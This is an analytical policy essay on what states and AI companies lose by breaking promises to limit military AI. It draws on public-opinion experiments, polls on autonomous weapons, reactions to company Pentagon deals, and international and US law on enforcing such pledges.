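Tomz (2007), in *Domestic Audience Costs in International Relations*, gave more than 1,000 American adults a story in which one country invades its neighbour. In one version, the president says the United States will stay out, and it does. In another, he threatens to push the invader back by force and then does nothing. The United States sends no troops in either version, so the difference in the president's approval measures the effect of the empty threat. Approval was 16 percentage points lower when he made the threat, and the gap was larger when he had escalated further before backing down.

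A promise to limit military AI is the reverse of a threat, because the leader breaks it by doing something he said he would not do. The closest test is *Backing Out or Backing In?*, for which Levy, McKoy and colleagues recruited 2,226 Americans online in 2014. They used much the same invasion story but added a version in which the president promises to stay out and then sends troops. Some participants also read that he had changed course because new information, backed by military experts, showed that sending troops was in the country's interest.

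| What the president said | What he did | Approval | Approval if he cited new information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would stay out | Stayed out | 51% | Not tested |
| Threatened force | Stayed out | 29% | 65% |
| Threatened force | Sent troops | 53% | Not tested |
| Would stay out | Sent troops | 41% | 51% |

A president who promised to stay out and then sent troops scored 12 points lower than one who sent troops after threatening to, with a margin of error from 4 to 19 points. Abandoning a threat lowered a president's score by 22 points. Levy and colleagues suggest that people may hear "we will stay out" as "we will stay out for now", which makes going in look less like a broken promise.

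The last column matters more for military AI, because a leader who dropped a limit on autonomous weapons would almost certainly cite new information, most likely that a rival was building them. When the president cited new information, the 12-point penalty shrank to 2, which is too small to distinguish from zero. Even when the story gave no reason, people were 8 points more likely to assume that the president had learned something new if he had gone in than if he had backed out.

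Joshua Kertzer and Ryan Brutger argued in 2016 that experiments like Tomz's mix two reactions. Some people dislike a president who says one thing and does another, and others dislike him for threatening war. Comparing an empty threat with a promise to stay out counts both reactions as disapproval of inconsistency. Their experiment separated the two and suggested that earlier work may have overestimated how much people care about inconsistency. *What is the mechanism underlying audience costs?* (2019) similarly criticizes the stories used in earlier surveys, and adds that people may simply think the leader is incompetent.

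The same argument changes how to read Levy's figures. Suppose a president loses 5 points for making a threat, whatever he does next. The penalty for abandoning the threat is then 17 points, not 22. The 12-point penalty for breaking a promise to stay out also changes, because it is measured against a president who threatened and then sent troops. He lost 5 points for the threat too, so the penalty rises to 17. Nobody has shown that the loss is 5 points, but a loss of that size would eliminate the public's apparently greater tolerance of broken promises of restraint.

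Hawks and doves may also differ in whether they punish a broken promise. Brutger and Kertzer later found that hawks, who favour military strength, worry about the damage inconsistency does to their country's reputation, while doves worry just as much about looking belligerent. Doves would object to a broken limit on AI weapons because of the weapon itself. Hawks would have to weigh their dislike of the broken promise against the appeal of the new capability.

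### Do real publics behave like this?

People in these experiments read a few sentences and answer a few minutes later, with no election, party or economy to think about. Snyder and Borghard (2011), in *The Cost of Empty Threats*, looked for the same reaction in real crises since 1945, including Suez, the Cuban missile crisis and the Iranian hostage crisis, and found hardly any sign of it. In these crises, the public cared far more about whether the policy was good than whether it matched what the leader had said. They found no case in which a dovish public punished a leader for failing to carry out a threat.

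A standard reply is that leaders who expect a heavy penalty don't bluff, so historians see only the cases where the penalty was small. Snyder and Borghard accept that leaders avoid reckless bluffs but think they do so mainly because bluffing is bad policy. This is hard to settle from history because the record would look the same under either explanation.

Their other finding, that leaders rarely make threats clear enough to be caught breaking them, applies more directly to AI. Leaders leave the time, place and trigger vague, so if they want to retreat they can say that the opponent's action wasn't the kind they meant, or that some minor gesture fulfilled the threat. Promises on military AI contain similar loopholes, such as the word "appropriate" in the Pentagon's directive.

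### Whether a treaty changes minds

If the public takes a promise in a treaty more seriously than one in a speech, governments could make their commitments on AI more believable by signing treaties. Experiments give modest support for that premise. Geoffrey Wallace found in 2013 that telling Americans about international agreements against torture lowered their support for torture.

In *Promises or Policies?*, Chaudoin (2012) used a trade agreement to test whether people care more about consistency or about the policy itself. People who already favoured or opposed trade protection reacted little when they learned that their leader had broken the agreement. Only those without a view reacted strongly. This pattern may not apply to weapons, because people may hold their views on weapons less firmly than their views on trade. If it does apply, a broken AI treaty would mostly affect the opinions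 of the undecided, who may be few. In a 2025 Gallup poll, 48% of Americans opposed their country developing AI-enabled autonomous weapons and 39% were in favour, leaving 13% who took neither side.

### What people think of autonomous weapons

Most polls find that more people oppose lethal autonomous weapons than support them. Human Rights Watch (2019) reported an Ipsos poll in 26 countries in which 61% were opposed and 22% in favor. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, which Human Rights Watch coordinates, paid for the poll. In 2013, the political scientist Charli Carpenter found that most of the US public opposed such weapons, including most military personnel.

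Horowitz (2016), in *Building social science knowledge on public attitudes and autonomous weapons*, defended a follow-up experiment in which he had repeated a version of Carpenter's question and then varied the circumstances. Support rose when he presented the weapons as more necessary, especially when people read that other countries or armed groups were developing them. He later told a student audience that support also rises if the weapons would protect American troops, according to The Colgate Maroon-News' *Public Attitude Toward Autonomous Weapons Systems*. Carpenter, in *How not to measure the public conscience* (2016), disputed that this showed the public was less opposed than her survey had suggested. They disagree partly about what a poll should measure, since a person can think a weapon is wrong and still want one if the enemy has it.

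Later surveys have also found an effect of rivals. In the Gallup survey, support for developing the weapons rose from 39% to 53% when respondents were asked to suppose that other nations had developed them first. Axios' *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them* (2025) named China in its headline, but the question was about other countries in general. *AI on the Battlefield?*, an experiment with 2,500 Americans, found the same shift when people read that rivals were already developing lethal autonomous weapons. Reading that allies were developing them had the same effect. Fear alone doesn't easily explain this, since an ally's weapons are not much of a threat. Some people may take it as a sign that the weapons are normal.

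The same experiment found that news of China building these weapons made Americans more willing to build them too, but did not change their support for global cooperation to limit AI on the battlefield. A government that wanted to negotiate limits would probably not face public opposition, and it would face little if it built the weapons in the meantime.

There is less evidence from outside the United States. Peace Research Center Prague's *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?* summarises an experiment that Ondřej Rosendorf and three colleagues ran in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China. Information about the risk of hitting the wrong target affected people similarly in all four countries. Whether the enemy was a terrorist group or an aggressive state made no significant difference. Support for using autonomous weapons was highest in China.

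For *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026), Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch surveyed 9,000 people in nine countries in January 2026. They asked respondents to rate, from 1 to 7, how appropriate six military uses of AI were. The uses ranged from analysing satellite images to a defence system that finds and destroys enemy units with no human involved. That last use scored lowest in every country, but its average fell below 4, the middle of the scale, only in Britain (3.89). The other uses scored higher, especially those that didn't kill anyone.

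The strongest predictor of support for military AI was how useful people thought AI was in general, followed by how hawkish they were. The belief that machines should never decide to kill was almost unrelated to support across the six uses taken together, and clearly related only to support for the fully autonomous weapon. People who thought AI riskier were slightly more in favour of military AI, perhaps because they expected other countries to use it. These are correlations from a single survey, so they cannot show what would change anyone's mind. They suggest a government would face the most trouble at home for breaking a promise about fully autonomous killing, and much less for breaking one about software that recommends targets to a person.

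### The experiment that is missing

No published experiment appears to have tested how people react when a government or a company breaks a pledge on military AI. The closest experiments either test broken promises on other subjects or study AI weapons with no promise involved. In *The political viability of AI on the battlefield*, for example, Zwald, Kennedy and Ozer (2025) asked Americans how much they blame a drone's operators when a mistake kills civilians, and varied how autonomous the system was.

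A simple experiment could measure the penalty for breaking a promise not to field an autonomous weapon. One group would read that a government had fielded the weapon and had never said anything about it. A second would read that it had fielded the same weapon after promising not to, and a third that it had broken the promise because a rival had moved first. The difference between the first two groups would measure the penalty, and the third group would show how much of it remained when the government had that excuse. With about 370 people in each group, as Levy and colleagues had, the margin of error on a difference is about 7 points. Reliably detecting a 5-point penalty would require roughly 1,600 in each.

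Even that experiment would overstate the loss of approval in practice, because everyone in it learns of the breach. If breaking a promise lowers approval by 12 points among people who know about it, and only a quarter of voters know, approval falls by about 3 points overall. Approval of how a president handled one episode also differs from a vote, which depends on many other things.

### What companies have lost

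ITIF (2026), a Washington technology think tank, published a poll of 1,976 American adults about the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon. The poll was taken on 25 February 2026, while Anthropic was still deciding how to answer the Pentagon's ultimatum. In it, 53% said AI companies should be allowed to block uses of their technology such as domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons, and 29% said companies must give the military full access. On AI-controlled weapons, 21% favoured deploying them and 49% supported researching them without deploying them.

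The wording of survey questions on this subject can easily skew the answers. Rocco's *New Poll*, written for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, reports that 75% of Americans want meaningful human judgment in decisions on lethal force. The alternative was to leave those decisions "entirely to AI systems", which few people would choose. The figures also describe what people would like companies to do, and most respondents had never had to give up a product over the issue.

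OpenAI announced its Pentagon agreement on 28 February. Sensor Tower, a firm that estimates app use, calculated that Americans uninstalled the ChatGPT app that day at almost four times the previous day's rate. Claude became the most downloaded free app in Apple's American store. OpenAI revised the contract on 2 March.

Customers may have punished OpenAI and gotten results within three days, but the company also faced criticism from its own staff and the press, and no public evidence separates the effects. The estimates mostly cover the first few days, so they do not show how many people had reinstalled the app a month later. A fourfold rise in uninstalls may still be a small share of ChatGPT's users. Claude's rise had other possible causes, since Anthropic had advertised during the Super Bowl three weeks earlier and the president's attack on the company was widely reported. OpenAI also had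 not exactly broken a promise that weekend. It had deleted its ban on military uses two years earlier, and nobody reported a rush to uninstall ChatGPT then.

Share prices ought to offer a cleaner measure. Economists often compare a company's share price just after an announcement with the price they would expect given the rest of the market. OpenAI and Anthropic were both private in February 2026, so neither had a publicly traded share price. Google's parent, Alphabet, is public, but Google dropped its weapons ban on 4 February 2025, the same day that Alphabet reported its quarterly results. The shares fell more than 7% the next day, and commentators blamed slow growth in cloud computing and heavy planned spending. Any effect of the weapons decision can't be separated from the reaction to the results. No study seems to have isolated such an effect or measured whether a policy reversal made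 hiring harder.

Staff reactions are better documented, mostly in petitions. The 4,000 Google employees who protested in 2018 were nearly 5% of the workforce at the time, while the thousand or so who signed in 2026 were about 0.5%. Signing is much easier than resigning, though, and for each person who resigned in 2018, more than 300 signed and stayed. In a 2019 survey by Baobao Zhang and colleagues, most machine learning researchers strongly opposed work on lethal autonomous weapons, but very few strongly opposed work on military logistics. A company could therefore take on a lot of military business before most of its researchers objected. Researchers who answer surveys may also have stronger opinions than those who don't.

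### The KAIST boycott

In February 2018 KAIST, a leading South Korean technical university, opened a centre for military AI with Hanwha Systems, an arms maker. In April more than 50 AI researchers from 30 countries, organised by Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales, announced that they would not visit KAIST, host its staff or work with it until its president promised that the centre would not develop autonomous weapons without meaningful human control. They later lifted the boycott.

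The president, Sung-Chul Shin, gave that assurance almost at once, and Walsh called off the boycott within a week. The threat worked because a university depends on foreign colleagues and because the signatories asked for something specific. KAIST also had to change very little to comply. The university said it had never meant to build such weapons, which may be true, and the centre stayed open. The researchers had a promise but no way to check it, so they would have learned of a breach only if someone at the centre had told them or published the work.

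### Who would punish, and what they would see

| Who might punish | Target | What they can do | What they can see | Evidence of the cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voters | State | Withdraw support | Announcements, leaks | 12 points in an invented crisis; nothing on AI |
| Allies | State | Share less, trust later promises less | Shared operations and intelligence | No experiment on AI |
| Rivals | State | Drop their own restraint | Tests, deployments, whatever their spies find | Historical cases, such as the return to nuclear testing in 1961 |
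| Customers | Company | Leave | Published policies, announced deals | A surge of uninstalls, followed for a few days |
| Staff | Company | Petition, leak, resign | Projects inside the company, seldom classified use | Many signatures, few resignations |
| Investors | Company | Sell | Much the same as customers | No study that isolates it |
| Governments | Company | Award or withhold contracts | How their own forces use the product | Anthropic's losses, for keeping its limits |

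Voters are less able than a rival's intelligence services to detect a broken promise. They may mind, but the government will have an explanation ready by the time they hear of it.

Customers are in a similar position, except that they can switch chatbots in minutes without waiting for an election. That makes a company easier to punish than a government for something visible, such as signing a contract, and it may explain why OpenAI reacted so quickly. But customers can't see what happens under the contract afterwards, so their ability to switch gives the company little reason to worry about it.

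Large business customers could do more than individuals to penalize a broken promise, because their contracts are bigger and their lawyers can ask questions. But those that contacted Anthropic were worried about the government's action against the company, not about any broken promise.

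## Legal penalties for states and for companies

A court can do things that voters and customers can't, such as ordering a party to hand over its records. But it can act only if the promise created a legal duty, somebody has the right to bring a case, and the court has jurisdiction over the party that broke the promise. Promises on military AI usually fail at least one of these conditions, and those made by states tend to fail different ones from those made by companies.

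### When a government's own words bind it

In 1973 Australia and New Zealand asked the International Court of Justice, the UN court that settles disputes between states, to stop French nuclear tests in the atmosphere over the South Pacific. France refused to take part, but while the cases were pending its leaders repeatedly said in public that these tests would soon end. In June 1974 the president's office announced that France would be ready to move its tests underground after that summer's series. France told New Zealand in a diplomatic note that the summer's tests would be the last of their type "in the normal course of events". The president left out that qualification at a press conference in July, as did the defence minister in October when he ruled out atmospheric tests for 1975.

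The International Court of Justice (1974) held, by nine votes to six, that these statements together bound France. A state binds itself when it makes a declaration publicly and intends to be bound by it. No other state has to accept the promise or give anything in return, and a spoken promise counts as much as a written one. The judges inferred France's intention from the words and the circumstances. They added that France had not kept an arbitrary power to change its mind.

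Australia had argued that France had made no binding promise. Its attorney-general told the Senate that the French foreign minister's statement fell "far short of an undertaking". By finding that the promise was binding, the court could declare the dispute over without deciding whether the tests had been illegal. *Word Made Law*, a scholarly comment on the case, argues that the court chose to avoid that question, and that France might well have ignored an unfavourable ruling. The precedent is somewhat weaker than it looks, because the judgment only required France to do what it had already announced.

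France's promise also turned out to be narrow. In 1995 France announced eight more tests in the Pacific, all underground, and New Zealand tried to reopen its case. According to the summary of the International Court of Justice's *Request for an Examination of the Situation* (1995), the court refused by 12 votes to 3 because France had promised only to stop testing in the atmosphere. Judge Weeramantry dissented, pointing out that New Zealand was complaining of the same harm from the same cause as in 1973. Under the majority's approach, a government that promised not to field autonomous drones could field autonomous boats without breaking its promise.

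The International Law Commission (2006), a UN body of legal experts, later drew up ten principles from this and other cases. A declaration creates obligations only if its terms are clear and specific, and any doubt about its scope counts in favour of the state that made it. Heads of state, heads of government and foreign ministers can bind their country because of their office, while other officials need authority in the area concerned. A state cannot revoke a binding declaration arbitrarily. Whether a revocation is arbitrary depends on the declaration's terms, how far others have relied on it, and whether circumstances have fundamentally changed.

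Courts do not readily treat a state's public statements as legally binding. Mali's president once told a journalist that his government would accept a mediation commission's ruling on a disputed border, even if it put the frontier through the capital. The International Court of Justice held that the remark created no legal obligation.

Suppose a president told the UN General Assembly that her country would never field weapons that attack people without an operator approving each target. A court might well hold her country to this promise, because she has the authority to bind her country, the statement is public, and its terms are specific. If she promised only "appropriate" human judgment, a court would have little to enforce. If a rival later fielded weapons that attack without this approval, she could argue that circumstances had fundamentally changed and withdraw the promise.

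Most actual statements on military AI fall well short of her promise. *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* (Steene and Jenks, 2023) explains the declaration that the United States launched that year. Steene, a Pentagon policy adviser, helped to develop it, and Jenks advises the US Army on the law of war. They write that the declaration is not legally binding and does not add to or change its endorsers' obligations under international law. A government that endorsed it would therefore break no law by ignoring all ten of its measures. Deliberately attacking civilians with an AI system would violate the law of war whether or not the government had endorsed the declaration.

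The statement Biden and Xi agreed on in Lima comes closer to a binding commitment, since both men could bind their countries. But it affirmed the need for human control over nuclear decisions without saying what either government would do about it. The American pledge to stop destructive anti-satellite tests is a better candidate because it names a specific act. A vice president announced it, though, so a court would also have to ask whether she had authority to bind the country.

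### What a treaty adds

A treaty removes most of the doubt about whether a state meant to be bound. The 1969 *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* sets the general rules. The United States has never ratified it but accepts many of its rules as customary law.

Under Article 60 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a state commits a material breach if it repudiates a treaty without a right to do so or violates a provision essential to the treaty's purpose. Suppose 40 states agreed to ban AI systems that launch attacks without human approval. Filing an annual report a month late would probably not be a material breach, but fielding a banned system would be. The other 39 states could then agree unanimously to suspend or end the treaty, either with the offender alone or among all 40. A state specially affected by the breach, such as a neighbour facing the new weapons, could suspend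 the treaty between itself and the offender without the others' agreement. If the breach radically changed every party's position, as a breach of a disarmament treaty may, any of the 39 could suspend its own obligations.

These remedies only release the other parties from their promises, as the United States released itself from the INF Treaty. That deters a state that values its rivals' restraint but does little to deter one that expects to win an arms race. A party may also prefer not to use them, because ending a ban among 40 states over one state's cheating would free the other 39 to build the weapon.

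The Vienna Convention makes an exception for provisions that protect people in treaties of a humanitarian character, which the other parties may not suspend in response to a breach. The Geneva talks on autonomous weapons take place under a treaty of this kind. A rule against using such weapons on people would arguably fall within the exception, so a state whose enemy broke the rule would have to keep obeying it. That would be better for civilians, but it would remove the Vienna Convention's main penalty.

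States can also withdraw from a treaty under its terms. If it has no withdrawal terms, a party may leave only if the parties intended to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies it, and must give at least twelve months' notice. Arms control treaties usually allow withdrawal on three to six months' notice if "extraordinary events" have jeopardised a state's supreme interests, and the departing state judges whether they have. The Geneva treaty is stricter. It requires a year's notice, and a state that is at war when the year ends stays bound until the fighting is over. The same rule would apply to a new protocol on autonomous weapons under that treaty, so a government could not withdraw in the middle of a war, when it would most want to. A government that had endorsed a non-binding declaration could abandon it immediately.

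### What an injured state may do

A state that breaks an international obligation must end the breach and make full reparation for the injury. Compensation covers only damage that can be valued in money. If an army fielded forbidden software but never used it, its government might owe no reparation beyond an acknowledgement and an apology.

The injured state may also take countermeasures, which means suspending one of its own obligations towards the offender to make it comply. For instance, it might stop honouring a trade or aviation agreement. Normally it must first call on the offender to comply, give notice and offer to negotiate. The measure must be proportionate to the injury, and the state must lift it once the offender complies. The state may not use force, suspend protections for human rights or take reprisals that humanitarian law forbids.

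None of this is available against a state that ignores a non-binding declaration, because the state has broken no obligation. Other governments can still take steps that were already lawful, such as cutting aid, expelling diplomats, ending joint exercises or refusing to sell advanced chips. These steps may well hurt more than suspending a trade agreement, so replacing a declaration with a treaty changes the likely penalty for a powerful state less than it might seem.

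### Courts that need consent

Even a clear breach of a binding promise may never reach a judge, because the International Court of Justice can hear a case only if both states have consented. A state can consent in advance to cases from any other state that has done the same. The American Society of International Law's *International Law in Brief* counted 75 such states after Iceland joined them in February 2026, about 39% of the UN's members. Britain is the only permanent member of the Security Council among them. France withdrew its consent in January 1974, while the nuclear tests cases against it were pending, and the United States did so in the 1980s.

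Countries that consent to the jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice often make exceptions. Germany's consent excludes disputes over deploying its armed forces abroad, and since 2017 Britain's has excluded most claims about nuclear weapons. Canada narrowed its consent in 2023. A government worried about lawsuits over military AI could add a similar exception, though it would have to do so before anyone sued.

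A treaty can also contain a clause that sends disputes about it to the court. The Congressional Research Service's *The Jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice (ICJ)* notes that Nicaragua used both routes when it sued Germany in 2024 over German support for Israel's war in Gaza. Nicaragua invoked both countries' general consent to the court's jurisdiction and the disputes clause of the Genocide Convention. If governments ever agreed a treaty on autonomous weapons, such a clause would matter as much as the wording of the ban. The clause would have no effect in a non-binding declaration, because there would be no legal obligations to dispute.

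A state that wins a case at the International Court of Justice may still be unable to make the other side comply. In 1986 the court ruled against the United States for supporting an armed rebellion in Nicaragua. The United States then vetoed a Security Council resolution calling for full and immediate compliance, as Security Council Report's *S/18428* records. China, France, Russia and Britain could also veto such resolutions, and these five countries include several whose military AI most worries other governments.

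### False statements by companies

A company that does business in the United States can't refuse to appear before an American court. Finding a law that it has broken is harder, since companies are generally free to abandon their plans. The best candidates are the laws against misleading investors and consumers.

In March 2024 the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets, announced its first cases over false claims about AI. According to the SEC (2024), an investment firm called Delphia said for about four years that it used clients' data to improve AI that predicted which companies would do well, but it had no such capability. The SEC also found that Global Predictions had falsely described itself as the first regulated AI financial adviser. Delphia paid $225,000 and Global Predictions paid $175,000, without admitting or denying the findings.

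These cases would be hard to extend to a broken promise on military AI. According to Mayer Brown's *Securities and Exchange Commission Brings First Enforcement Actions Over “AI-Washing”* (2024), the charges came under Sections 206(2) and 206(4) of the Investment Advisers Act, which applies to firms that advise on investments. Those sections don't require the regulator to prove that a firm meant to deceive. Against a listed AI company, the regulator would more likely use the general ban on securities fraud, which usually requires proof that the company knew its statement was false or was reckless about whether it was true.

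Delphia also misdescribed what it was doing at the time. A company that says "We will not supply targeting software" misleads investors at that moment only if it doesn't mean it, so it could sincerely say this in March and change its mind in June. "We do not supply targeting software" is a claim of fact, and it would be false if the company repeated it in July, after its first delivery. Outsiders who want an enforceable promise should therefore ask companies to report each year on what they have sold.

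The statement must also matter to a reasonable investor. In 2017 a federal appeals court rejected a claim by Hewlett-Packard's shareholders that the company's published code of ethics had misled them because its chief executive had broken it. The court treated the code as aspirational. A ban on weapons work is more specific, but the money at stake may be too small to matter much to investors. The Pentagon contract that Anthropic lost was worth at most about 0.01% of the company's value when it went public. Lawyers would have to argue that the promise mattered for another reason, such as its effect on customers and staff.

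The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against companies that deceive consumers. It asks whether a claim would probably mislead people acting reasonably and affect what they choose. A company's false claim that it refuses weapons work might meet this standard if people chose its chatbot for that reason, though nobody seems to have tested this. Consumers can't sue under this law themselves, and the FTC usually can't fine a company for a first deception. It can obtain an order and seek penalties if the company breaks it. Facebook's $5 billion penalty in 2019 was for violating a 2012 order about its privacy promises.

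The FTC has also brought cases over AI. In 2024 DoNotPay, which had advertised a "robot lawyer", agreed to pay $193,000. Like the SEC's cases, this case concerned claims about what a product could do. No regulator appears to have brought a case over a company's promise to limit military work.

### What a usage policy obliges a company to do

A usage policy is part of the contract between a company and its customers. It lets the company cut off customers who break the rules but generally doesn't require it to. People who live where an army might use the software are not parties to the contract, so they normally can't sue the company for failing to enforce the policy.

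A company can usually change its policy for the future, but privacy cases limit its ability to apply changes retroactively. In 2004 the FTC settled with Gateway Learning, which had promised not to share customers' personal information, then changed its policy and applied the change to information it had already collected. Those customers had provided their information in reliance on the old promise. A customer who gains permission to do military work has lost nothing, and members of the public who liked the old rule gave the company nothing in exchange for it. OpenAI and Google therefore probably gave nobody a legal claim when they deleted their bans. Leaving the bans in place and ignoring them would have carried a greater legal risk.

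This has the perverse effect that a company may be sued for breaking a published limit but is probably safe if it deletes the limit first. Anthropic needed nobody's permission to drop its pause pledge in February, although *The World Has Arms Control Regimes* (Sofi, 2026) describes the pledge as a binding commitment. It was binding only in the sense that the company had said so. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, said that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

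A negotiated contract is firmer because neither side can rewrite it alone. If the Pentagon used OpenAI's models to cross one of the contract's limits, OpenAI could complain, but it could also waive the breach, and the public could not object. A company that insists on a limit also takes a legal risk. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the appeals court that ruled against Anthropic held that the Pentagon may exclude a supplier for refusing contract terms.

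### Laws on AI that leave out armies

Legislators have begun to turn some voluntary promises into legal duties, but mostly not for military work. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers of the most advanced AI models to publish how they manage catastrophic risks. It also forbids materially false statements about those risks, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. This comes close to a law against breaking a safety pledge, but its definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful activity by the federal government, and developers may redact what they publish to protect national security. The law would probably not cover a company that broke a promise not to sell targeting software to the Pentagon.

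New York's RAISE Act will impose similar duties from 2027. Sofi notes that neither law specifically addresses the tests companies run to see whether their models could help someone make weapons. He adds that the OPCW, the chemical weapons inspectorate, can't compel a private company to submit those tests for review. An international body can impose obligations on companies only through its member governments.

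The European Union's AI Act has a broader exclusion. Article 2(3) exempts AI systems supplied or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether the supplier is a ministry or a private firm. If an army's facial recognition software also went to the border police for ordinary law enforcement, the Act would cover that second use. A targeting program that only armies use would remain exempt, even if it were built on a general-purpose model.

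One argument for these exclusions is that armies already have their own rules, including the law of war, and that a civilian regulator should not decide which weapons a country may have. But those rules bind the army, not the supplier, and do not require anyone to keep a supplier's promises.

### The contractor's defence and the secrecy of the evidence

If someone injured by military software sues its maker in the United States, the maker may be able to rely on *Boyle v. United Technologies*, a 1988 Supreme Court case. David Boyle, a Marine helicopter co-pilot, drowned after his aircraft crashed off the coast of Virginia. His father argued that the escape hatch was defective because it opened outwards, against the pressure of the water. By five votes to four, the court held that a military supplier is not liable under state law for a design defect if the government approved reasonably precise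 specifications, the equipment conformed to them, and the supplier warned the government of dangers that it knew about and the government did not.

The court said the defence would not apply if an official simply ordered stock helicopters by model number, because the government would have no particular interest in which way their hatches opened. A general chatbot that the Pentagon buys ready-made resembles the stock helicopter, while a model built to a Pentagon specification that calls for "minimal refusal rates" is closer to the helicopter in Boyle. A company that removed its safeguards at the Pentagon's request might therefore be better protected than one that sold its ordinary product, provided it gave proper warning.

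Government secrecy can end a case against a private company before any of this comes up, even when the government isn't defending the company. In 2010 a federal appeals court dismissed a lawsuit by five men who said the CIA had flown them to places where they were tortured. They had sued a Boeing subsidiary for helping to plan the flights. The court ruled, six to five, that the company could not defend itself without the risk of exposing state secrets.

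Secrecy can also keep a supplier and the Pentagon from enforcing their contract. After the US Navy cancelled a stealth aircraft in 1991, the builders said the government had withheld technical knowledge they needed. The Supreme Court ruled in 2011 that it could not judge that defence without exposing secrets, and it granted neither side relief. If OpenAI and the Pentagon disagreed about whether a classified program had crossed a red line, a court might likewise refuse to rule for either.

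### The same promise, broken twice

Suppose a president tells the UN in January 2027 that her country "will not supply targeting software to any foreign army". The same month, a company listed in New York says in its annual report that it "does not supply" such software and will not start. In March, the country and the company both secretly begin supplying the software to an army that is fighting its neighbour. The company expects to make $50 million. It repeats the statement in its next annual report.

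The neighbour collects wreckage, which doesn't reveal who wrote the code. Two years later, an engineer who worked on both projects leaks the delivery records. Until then, the company was more likely than the government to be caught, because its staff could report it to the SEC and earn a share of any large penalty, whereas an official who reported the government's deliveries might have gone to prison.

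The neighbour can make a claim against the supplying state. A head of state made the promise publicly and in specific terms, so it probably created a legal duty. Because the promise was to the world at large, other states can also demand that the deliveries stop. The neighbour and other states can get a judgment only if the supplying state has accepted the court's jurisdiction, and to win compensation they may have to prove how much of the damage the software caused. If the supplying state has not accepted jurisdiction, the neighbour can take countermeasures, but these may have little effect if the neighbour is small and at war.

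The neighbour has no obvious claim against the company, because securities law protects investors. Suppose investors bought 20 million shares after the false report, and the price fell by $3 when the leak appeared. Their loss would be at most $60 million, somewhat more than the company earned, although most such cases settle for far less. If the price didn't move, they would have no loss to recover. The SEC could still seek a penalty, but one the size of Delphia's would be less than half a percent of the profit. The people the software was used to target would receive nothing in either case.

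If the company had removed the statement in February 2027 and begun deliveries in March, it would probably have broken no law. The president would have had more trouble withdrawing her promise, because she would have needed a non-arbitrary reason. International law therefore binds a state to a clear promise more strictly than American law binds a company, but the state can usually avoid going to court.

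| | State | Listed company |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Rival intelligence services or leaks; officials who talk risk prison | Staff, customers, journalists; the SEC rewards whistleblowers, but classified work is hard to report |
| Claimant | The injured state; others if the promise was made to all. None if the declaration was not binding | Investors who bought shares and lost money; the SEC and FTC. Rarely the people harmed |
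| Court | International Court of Justice, only with consent | US federal court, without consent, unless state secrets end the case |
| Likely sanction | An order to stop, possibly compensation, countermeasures; a permanent member can veto enforcement by the Security Council | Settlement with investors, a civil penalty or an order against repeating it; probably nothing if the company withdrew the promise first |
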